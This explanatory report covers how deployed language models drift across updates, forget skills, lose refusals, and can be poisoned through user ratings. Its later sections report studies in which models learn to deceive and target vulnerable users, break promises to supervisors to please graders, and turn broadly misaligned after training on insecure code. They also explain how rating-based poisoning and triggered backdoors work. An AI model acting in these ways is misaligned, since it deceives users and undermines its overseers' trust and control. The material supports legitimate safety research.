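| GPT-4's result | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly answers sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Answers them when a known jailbreak is added | 78% | 31% |
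| Answers opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Produces code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Produces correct code once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows about code explain much of the criticism the paper received. The June version was better at solving the problems but didn't follow the instruction to return only code as well. It put formatting marks around its code, which would make the code display neatly in a chat window but caused an automatic judge to reject it. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, pointed out that the test had counted this formatting against the model without checking whether the code was correct.

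The critique also objected that every number in the original mathematics test was prime. It tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version seemed to be checking for divisors, so the apparent collapse in accuracy was largely a change in the default guess.

Chen and colleagues later added composites, and the March version still scored 84% on the mix of primes and composites. That seems to contradict the critique, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. The critique excluded numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four-fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently spot many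 of these easy ones. The June version no longer wrote out its steps, even when told to, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

The 2023 results are sound evidence that GPT-4's behavior changed, but poor evidence that it became less capable. A change in behavior can still cause problems for customers. For example, a program that sends the model's code straight to a server will break when the model adds formatting marks, even if the code is good.

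Outside testing can show that two versions differ, as it did here, but only someone with access to the training process can find out whether deployment data caused the difference. Even a provider's own description can be ambiguous. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean that OpenAI trained the model on ratings or that its staff read complaints and changed the training themselves. The reduction in thinking time in January 2026 was a response to users' preferences but required no training.

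### Behavior changes measured in 2025 and 2026

A more recent reversal was in some ways larger. In early October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, OpenAI's alias for the GPT-5 model in ChatGPT, on 14 opening prompts from the benchmark SpiralBench. They compared the results with SpiralBench's own run of the same prompts in mid-August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much negative behavior as positive. By October, positive behavior exceeded negative by a similar factor. Results for `chatgpt-4o-latest` stayed roughly the same over those weeks, which makes it less likely that the reversal came from a difference in how the two teams ran the test.

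Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but a swing this large is hard to attribute to chance. A likely explanation is the GPT-5 Instant update that OpenAI began rolling out on October 3, after training the model to recognize distress and calm conversations down. OpenAI credited advice from mental health experts and did not mention user ratings. The October tests ran so close to the rollout that they may not have used the updated version.

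Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice while researchers were designing the test for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measured how often models tried to persuade people of harmful things. In categories such as committing physical violence, the June 2025 version attempted this about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier versions. The researchers partly credit their own work for the drop, so the most likely cause is deliberate safety training.

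*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) ran identical tests on models from four years of releases. Whether a model kept its position under pressure depended mostly on its generation, while how it did so depended on which company built it. Some coding agents also behaved differently when the same model ran in different software. The tests compared releases and did not identify what caused the differences.

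*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to monitor a model continuously than asking it test questions. The study sent a model the single letter "x" every hour, requested one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the study compared averages from adjacent 24-hour periods and counted only large jumps. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a short multiple-choice test every hour.

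For more than four months in 2025, researchers tracked 189 model endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) and found 37 suspected changes. None occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose users might expect more stability. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

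The method can't distinguish new weights from new serving software. For open-weight models, new software seems more likely, because a host has little reason to retrain a published model and keep its name. The results are therefore better evidence of unannounced changes than of continued learning. They also don't show whether customers would notice a change, since a tiny shift in probabilities may leave nearly every answer the same.

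The behavioral studies generally don't establish how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, makes this criticism of several, including *ChatLog* and the studies of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Chen and colleagues came closest to doing so by running the same GPT-3.5 snapshots twice on the opinion survey. Between runs, the March version's answers changed on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7%, well below the 27% that changed from March to June. Without a similar check, the "roughly unchanged" result for `chatgpt-4o-latest` could hide a moderate shift.

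### Why a frozen model can still get worse

Freezing the weights would prevent many of these changes but leave a customer exposed to data drift. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp et al., 2022) studied how four standard kinds of prediction model age when they are kept fixed: a form of linear regression, two methods that combine decision trees, and a small neural network. The models predicted the next day's weather, delays at hospital clinics, flight delays and stock prices.

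For each combination of model and dataset, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. They picked a random date, trained the model on the previous year of data, then froze it and tested it on data from a later date. Their measure was the model's error at the later date relative to its error when new:

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ is the deployment date and dT is the model's age. A value of 2 means the error has doubled. Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. In some it declined gradually, while in others the model worked well for a year and then failed abruptly.

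The 91% figure may include mild cases, because the paper does not give the cutoff for counting a model as degraded. The 128 combinations also overlap heavily, because 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports or stocks. The models predicted single numbers from tables of data, so the percentage can't be applied to a language model that drafts letters.

Vela and colleagues chose only models that predicted well at first and datasets without abrupt changes, which should have favored stability. Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, the regression model remained stable while the neural network got worse, although both had trained on the same data. How long a frozen model stays accurate therefore depends on the model as well as on how much the world changes.

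A model can also seem to get worse because people's standards have risen, even if its answers are as good as before. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They included only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by an estimated 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share also rose among returning voters, whom the website identified by network address, so a change in who was voting cannot explain all of the increase. The researchers had no access to the prompts, but the increase remained after they adjusted for recorded features such as language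 and difficulty.

In the 2024 votes, however, people who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often as before, even though their standard for an acceptable answer had changed. A thumbs-down depends on that standard, so a provider that trains on several months of ratings may be mixing lenient judgments with strict ones. A fall in ratings after an update may also come partly from users who have since tried something better.

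## Why can an update that improves the average break what a customer relies on?

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claim letters, and an update raises its accuracy from 90% to 92%. Out of every 100 letters, the old version got 10 wrong and the new version gets 8 wrong. The update may have fixed two errors and added none. But it could also have reached 92% by fixing all 10 old errors and getting 8 letters wrong that the old version sorted correctly.

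A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Every negative flip is an error by the new version, so at most 8% of the letters here can be negative flips. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 7% would be negative flips (0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%).

A new error can also do more harm than the one it replaced. The insurer's staff have probably learned which letters the old version mishandled and check those by hand, but nobody checks the letters where the new errors occur. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Apple, argues that swapping one wrong answer for a different wrong answer can be harmful, because users may have worked out how to cope with the first.

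### How often updates cause negative flips

Echterhoff and colleagues measured flips in updates to small open-weight models that are now several generations old. They gave the old and new versions of each model the same extra training for a task, then compared their answers question by question. The last column below shows the number of flips divided by the number of questions the old version answered correctly.

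| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flips, share of all questions | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, sentence completion | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Llama 1 to 2, everyday physical reasoning | 74.9% | 74.8% | 11.6% | 15% |
| Llama 1 to 2, school mathematics | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |
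| Phi 1.5 to 2, sentence completion | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |

Llama's accuracy on sentence completion barely changed, yet about one answer in five went from right to wrong or the reverse. Some of these changes are luck. The physical reasoning questions offer two options, so a model that guesses is right half the time, and an update can change its guesses. The mathematics results are harder to attribute to luck, because a model rarely guesses the exact number. Llama 2 was clearly better at mathematics than Llama 1 but still failed a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved.

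The problem persists in newer models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In each of five updates, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems that the old one had solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. That was at least 8% of the problems the old version had solved. One Qwen update changed the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from blue whale to howler monkey.

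These are whole new releases, and an update made to a coding model every five hours changes far less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) covers a case closer to that one. It counts the answers that were right before a round of post-training and wrong after it. When the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, as any deployed assistant has, a small amount of further training caused little forgetting and little improvement on other tasks. Larger amounts had mixed effects. This is reassuring about any single small update, but many small updates eventually add up to the larger amounts.

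### Preventing flips, or predicting them

MUSCLE is also the name of a training method that Echterhoff and colleagues propose for reducing flips. It trains an adapter, a small set of weights added to the new model, using the old and new task models as teachers. At each token of the training text, the method checks whether the adapted model predicts the right token. If it does, training moves its probabilities towards the new task model's. Otherwise, training moves them towards the old task model's, since the old model may have predicted the token correctly.

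For the Llama update on sentence completion, the method cut negative flips by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%. If flips had fallen only in proportion to errors, they would have dropped to about 7.8%, so the lower error rate accounts for roughly 60% of the reduction. The method helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate, as successive versions of a frequently updated product usually are. It helped little when the new version was much more capable, and in one Phi update it slightly increased flips.

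MUSCLE needs training examples with known answers for each task, which a provider won't have for most of what its customers do. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) offers a narrower remedy, for image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Extra categories shrink the margin by which the right answer beats the others, so a slight shift can overturn even a confident, correct answer. Harmon found that merging models, another popular remedy, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

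A provider could instead try to spot the risky cases as they arrive and send them to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer helped more often. No sign was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one. The approach also requires keeping the old model running and reading both models' internal probabilities. Customers of a closed model can't do either, though its provider can.

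### Why learning one thing damages another

Any change to a model can cause negative flips. Continued training can cause them through catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

A language model's skills share the same weights, as Barez pointed out about refusals. Training changes those weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the current batch of data:

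θ_new = θ − η∇L_new(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L_new is the error on the new data, ∇L_new is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is a small step size. For a small step, the error on an old task, L_old, changes by about

−η ∇L_old(θ) · ∇L_new(θ)

The old skill improves along with the new one if the two gradients point in similar directions, and gets worse if they point in opposing directions. L_old does not appear in the first formula, so nothing in the update prevents this decline unless the developer adds old examples or some other constraint.

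A large model can usually perform a new task equally well with many different settings of its weights, but some settings preserve its old skills better than others. How much the model forgets therefore depends on which setting training reaches.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether the attempt succeeded. They tested older abilities, such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They tried dozens of training settings for each method to compare the best trade-offs each offered between learning the new task and keeping older abilities.

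Reinforcement learning improved a model at the new task and hardly changed its scores on earlier tasks. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more of its earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues measured by the KL divergence:

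KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

π₀(y | x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π is the same for the trained model. The sum runs over possible answers, and the researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task. It is zero if training has changed nothing. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models it explained 71%.

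Reinforcement learning keeps the model closer to its original behavior because it trains on the model's own attempts. It can make answers the model already gives more common, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from elsewhere, however different they are from its own. To check this explanation, the researchers worked out which correct labels for the image task were closest to the original model's behavior. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from staying close to the original model, not from reinforcement learning itself.

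This favors Cursor's way of training, which uses fresh reactions to the current model's own output. It also suggests a practical check, because a provider can measure the divergence on its new data without a test for every skill its customers use. But the experiments covered single training runs on small models, not a long series of updates. Sheng and Lu also note that the measure's reliability is disputed, and that other work has found it limited and inconsistent. Even a reliable measure would predict only how much the model forgets, and an insurer needs to know which letters will be affected.

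### Google's "sleep" method

Researchers have also tried changing the model so that it stores new knowledge in separate weights. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model whose blocks of weights update at different speeds, with pauses for "sleep". Before a fast block overwrites what it has learned, the system activates a small set of extra weights in a slower block and trains only those to reproduce the earlier model's output. The slower block's older weights stay frozen to protect the knowledge they already store. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own practice material and is rewarded when training on it improves performance. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026.

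One experiment gave models material on two languages that were not in their training data, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model that only read the material in its prompt lost most of its gains when it had to handle both. The sleep version with three rounds of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning caused the model to forget at least one language.

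In a test of factual memory, a model trained on 200 passages and then answered questions about them without seeing the text. It scored 31.9% before this training and 32.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 43.2% with SEAL, an earlier self-training method, and 46.2% with the sleep method. Without dreaming, the step in which the model writes its own practice material, the sleep method's score fell to 36.2%, so most of the gain came from that material and less from the mechanism that protects old weights.

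The language experiment is the better evidence against forgetting, though it covered two languages, not a year of customer traffic. The main experiments measure knowledge and skill, so they don't show whether a model that sleeps would still refuse the requests it refused before.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Refusals seem to be among the easier habits to lose. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, without trying to make them less safe, then gave them 330 harmful requests. One pass through Alpaca, a popular collection, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. This is likely because nearly all the examples show an assistant doing as it is told, so training on them strengthens compliance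 in general.

Deployment data from a code editor would be similar in this respect, since almost every request is legitimate and the user wants it done. But the training method is different. Qi and colleagues trained the models to copy answers written elsewhere, the kind of training Shenfeld and colleagues found most destructive. Training on a model's own output might preserve its refusals too, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. And if users reward compliance, as in Barez's CodeBot example, reinforcement learning would directly train the model to refuse less.

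Providers can take steps with every update to reduce the damage. Qi and colleagues found that gentler training settings and mixing safety examples into the data both helped, although the safety examples did not fully restore the original behavior. In the later SafeAnchor experiments, models kept most of their safety score through several rounds of training.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehavior

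Training can also teach a model something much broader than the examples contain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none.

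In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The broad misbehavior almost disappeared. The code itself apparently mattered less than what it implied about the assistant, which in the original version was deceiving people who trusted it.

No provider would knowingly train on 6,000 examples of sabotage, and in real deployment data any insecure code that users accepted would be mixed with a lot of good code. The effect was also weaker on a wider set of questions than on the selected ones. It seems fairly easy to reverse once somebody notices it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior.

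Reward hacking is a more realistic cause of the same problem, because it arises in live training without anybody choosing bad examples. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehavior on unrelated prompts. Inoculation prompting can partly remedy this by adding an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the unwanted behavior. Training is then less likely to teach the model to defy instructions, which is much the same reason the security class made a difference. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalize badly. Composer's needless questions were a far milder hack than cheating on tests, and Cursor has not reported any wider effect from them.

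### Learning to manipulate the users who reward it

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models for user approval in several everyday roles, such as a therapy chatbot and a booking assistant. Another language model played the users and supplied the feedback. The trained models reliably learned extreme ways of gaming that feedback, including deception. For instance, a booking assistant could please a user by claiming that a failed booking had gone through.

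The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everybody else.

A example with invented numbers shows why training would produce this strategy. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 with every user, while a manipulative one scores 1.0 with the vulnerable 2% and 0.2 with the rest.

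| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.700 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.216 |
| Manipulative with the vulnerable 2% only | 0.706 |

The targeted strategy scores highest, as long as the model can tell the users apart. A provider tracking average satisfaction would see a tiny improvement. A reviewer who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of encountering no vulnerable users (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and professional testers who play ordinary customers might never see the behavior.

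The experiment's incentives closely resemble those of training on thumbs-up ratings, but its details are less similar. Simulated users are more predictable than real people, whose vulnerabilities may be harder to infer from a conversation. The simulated users' approval also dominated the training, whereas a commercial provider combines approval with other rewards, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update. Still, the experiment gives a reason to distrust averages whenever user approval is part of the reward.

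Williams and Carroll tried continuing safety training alongside training on user feedback, and using another model to filter out problematic answers. Both precautions helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leaving the model with subtler forms of manipulation. Providers may do better to keep user approval out of the reward in products such as therapy chatbots, where users' immediate reactions are a poor guide to their interests.

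### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to work out what is being scored and do that, whatever its developers or users want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards the right things.

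Their test makes the two come apart by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy uses the style in question, the result is

R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for)

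A positive gap means the model favors what the grader prefers. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't simply copy the behavior from them. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of users.

The researchers tested four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering. The version they tested had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over every rival grew during the run. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on an agent task about keeping a promise. It was smaller and less consistent on another set of agent tasks and on coding problems with a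 moral dilemma, and the researchers do not know why.

In another experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing its task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
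| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so teaching it that dishonesty is rewarded does not explain that rate. Its behavior changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint could behave well, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted would score well.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. When choosing between two coding styles, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

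This experiment is the most realistic of these in one respect, because the o3 run was real production training. But it is very different from continued learning, because the model learned mainly from automatically graded tasks and not from customers. When the reward comes from customers' reactions, what earns reward and what pleases customers overlap much more. They still differ wherever the scoring misrepresents the customer, as it did when Cursor's pipeline ignored broken tool calls. A reward-seeking model's behavior could also change when the provider corrects the reward, including in ways the provider did not intend.

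The size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run, the tasks were mostly short, and fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would get. However, Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training reliably removes reward-seeking, since it may only teach the model what graders reward in the situations that training covers.

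They suggest using the gap as an early warning during training, because a sudden rise could mean that training has begun to reward something the developers did not intend, but this use still needs validation. Each measurement also requires fine-tuning at least two copies of the model, so a provider that releases a checkpoint every few hours could probably measure the gap only occasionally.

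## Can one customer's inputs change the model for everyone else?

An update can damage a model by accident, but a customer can also try to damage it on purpose through data poisoning, which means supplying training data intended to give the model a behavior its provider does not want. For example, a company might want a shopping assistant to disparage a rival's product, or a criminal might want a coding assistant to leave out a security check. Laboratory experiments suggest that an ordinary user could sometimes poison a model through ratings alone, if the provider trained on those ratings without screening them.

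An attacker who is only a customer can choose what to type and which answers to rate up or down, but can't write the model's answers, edit the training data or get into the provider's computers. Most research on poisoning assumes a more powerful attacker, who can insert whole documents or rewritten answers into the training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, that poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, because most of that data is private. They name continued learning as an exception, because users generate the data.

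### Why rating one answer changes others

This attacker may be able to teach the model something new, even though a rating can only reward or penalize an answer the model has already given. The model's answers vary at random, so the attacker can ask a question many times and upvote only the answers they like. Training then makes that kind of answer more common.

The size of the effect depends on how undecided the model is. Suppose it gives a false answer with probability p and a true one otherwise, and a single adjustable number, s, sets the balance:

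p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

With the policy gradient method that Cursor uses for Tab, an upvote for the false answer raises s in proportion to the slope of log p, which is 1 − p. The attacker can give that upvote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability p. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p)

This equals 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. At 1% the attacker rarely sees the false answer, and at 99% there is little left to teach because the model already gives that answer almost every time.

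*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a prompt can itself make the model's answer vary from one attempt to the next. With suitable wording, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the answer the researchers wanted in 43% of attempts, and two small open-weight models did so in 47% and 68%.

The attacker wants the model to give the false answer when other people ask the question plainly, without the contrived wording. This can happen because the same weights produce both answers, so a change that makes a statement more likely in one context may also make it more likely in similar ones. Only experiments can show how far the change carries over.

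### What a few hundred ratings did to a small model

Hillel and colleagues ran those experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. They mixed poisoned ratings into a public collection of ordinary feedback, then trained the model on the mixture with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

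One attack tried to make the model say that an invented animal, the wag, exists. Another planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. A third encouraged the model to write code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the connection. The table gives the share of unwanted answers when the researchers later asked plain questions.

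| What the attack taught | Poisoned examples | Form of question | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 5% before, 65% after |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 34% before, 81% after |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Two options | 34% before, 73% after |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 53% after |
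| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% after |

The 65% result, a mild preference for the false claim, came from an attack whose prompts included the question that other users would ask. When the attack prompts left out that question, the model chose the false claim 51% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing. That was still a shift, because the model had firmly rejected the animal before training.

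The false-news result with 10,000 clean examples is more troubling because the attacker supplied only 1% of the data. At one rating a minute, a person could produce those 100 ratings in under two hours.

The open-ended code result is closest to what a customer would experience. A programmer who asked for a script to fetch data from a financial website would often get one that worked but left the connection open to interception. The model's scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of these attacks, so a provider that checked only such scores would not have detected them.

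### Where the attack failed

Invented facts rarely appeared in open-ended answers. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, the model gave its original answers when the question didn't offer the false claim as an option. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the claims appeared in 16% of answers, but an ordinary user could not expect to supply half of a large provider's ratings. Since customers mostly ask open questions, they would see less false information than the two-option scores suggest.

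Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack worked better because it strengthened a tendency the model already had, while the other attacks had to override what it had learned. If so, ratings are most dangerous where a model is choosing between two familiar behaviors, such as recommending one product or another, and are less suited to planting a new fact.

The training method also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The model then chose the false claim on 11% of two-option questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. *LLM Hypnosis* calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. The result suggests that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, though a provider using DPO might face much less risk.

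Hillel and colleagues used a script to assemble the poisoned conversations and assign the ratings. They did not attack a working product or try to get the data past a filter. A commercial provider would probably combine ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and a reward for correct answers would work against a false headline. The researchers acknowledge that they could not evaluate commercial safeguards, and they contacted major providers about the weakness.

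### Attackers who can write the answers

*LLM Hypnosis* also measured how much an attacker gains by writing the training examples directly. In that case, 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000 made the model choose the false claim on 97% of two-option questions and produce it in 93% of open-ended answers. Earlier studies mostly assumed that attackers could write training examples, so their success rates don't apply to someone who can only press a thumbs-up button.

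In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens if poisoned preferences reach the training data. They added 2,000 pairs of answers to a set of about 44,000. In the added pairs, the answer labeled as preferred praised or criticized a chosen company or group. They used the data to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer and scores the language model's attempts. The reward model ranked the planted answers above the original preferred answers 22% of the time on average before the poisoning and 88% afterwards. In most of their experiments, a single round of training with a poisoned reward model could double how often the language model gave answers like the planted ones.

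A provider that trains a reward model on customers' ratings faces the same risk of amplification, because the reward model would apply what it learned from a few hostile ratings to conversations that nobody rated.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 language models in *PoisonBench*. In one set of attacks, they altered 3% of the preference data so that a short phrase in the prompt would make the model mention a particular brand or political topic. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point to 82 across models. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for one with 14 billion weights and 54 for one with 32 billion.

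### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Volume alone may not protect a large provider from a hundred hostile ratings, even among millions. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on pretraining need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, not a fixed share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, a string of text chosen by the attacker.

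The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. The researchers found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. There, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

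Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues report that the effect grows with the logarithm of the share poisoned. But they altered part of a fixed dataset, so a larger share also meant a larger number, and their result doesn't show which of the two explains the effect.

At the traffic Cursor reports, its Tab model handles about 33 million requests in two hours, roughly the length of one training step. If an attack's success depends on the share of requests the attacker controls, matching the 1% used in the false-news test would take about 330,000 requests. If only the number matters, 100 might be enough.

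There are good reasons to doubt that an attack through customers' ratings would work with so few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who wrote whole documents, and a trigger separated the poisoned examples from the rest of the training data. Their fine-tuning data included one clean refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example. The refusals did not cancel the attack, because the model could learn to comply when the trigger was present and refuse when it was absent.

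Someone who wants to change the answers everyone receives has to change the response to an ordinary question, rather than one with a secret trigger, and other customers rate answers to that question too. If 100 hostile users upvote a false answer about the stock market while 10,000 honest users upvote true ones, training pushes the same answer in both directions, and the honest ratings should usually win. Hillel and colleagues think clean feedback failed to cancel their poison because it had little to do with the attacker's subject. That is plausible for a general collection of conversations, but less so for a popular question on a live product.

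The attacker's share of the ratings on one subject may therefore matter most. Unusual subjects would be the most vulnerable. A regional bank's overdraft terms, for example, might attract three honest ratings a month, which an attacker could outnumber in minutes. If the bank has opted out of training, its own employees' ratings won't help correct the model either.

Later training may also weaken the effect of poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues used poisoned data to make a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining it on clean text, the behavior slowly weakened. They did not test whether behavior introduced in pretraining would survive post-training. If a product keeps learning from ratings, though, an attacker can keep adding poisoned ones.

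### Attacks on live products

Spam filters learned from their users long before chatbots did. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The attacker could also make it block particular emails the victim wanted.

Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts are good evidence that people will organize to corrupt a feedback system when they can profit from it. However, a spam filter makes a much simpler decision than a language model, and spammers gain directly from every message that gets through.

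The best-known chatbot case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and took offline within 16 hours, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. There is little public evidence that hostile users retrained Tay, although people often cite it as an example of this. A news report from the following day, preserved in the AI Incident Database, found that many of the worst posts were copies of users' words, because Tay would repeat a phrase on request, which a bot can do without learning anything.

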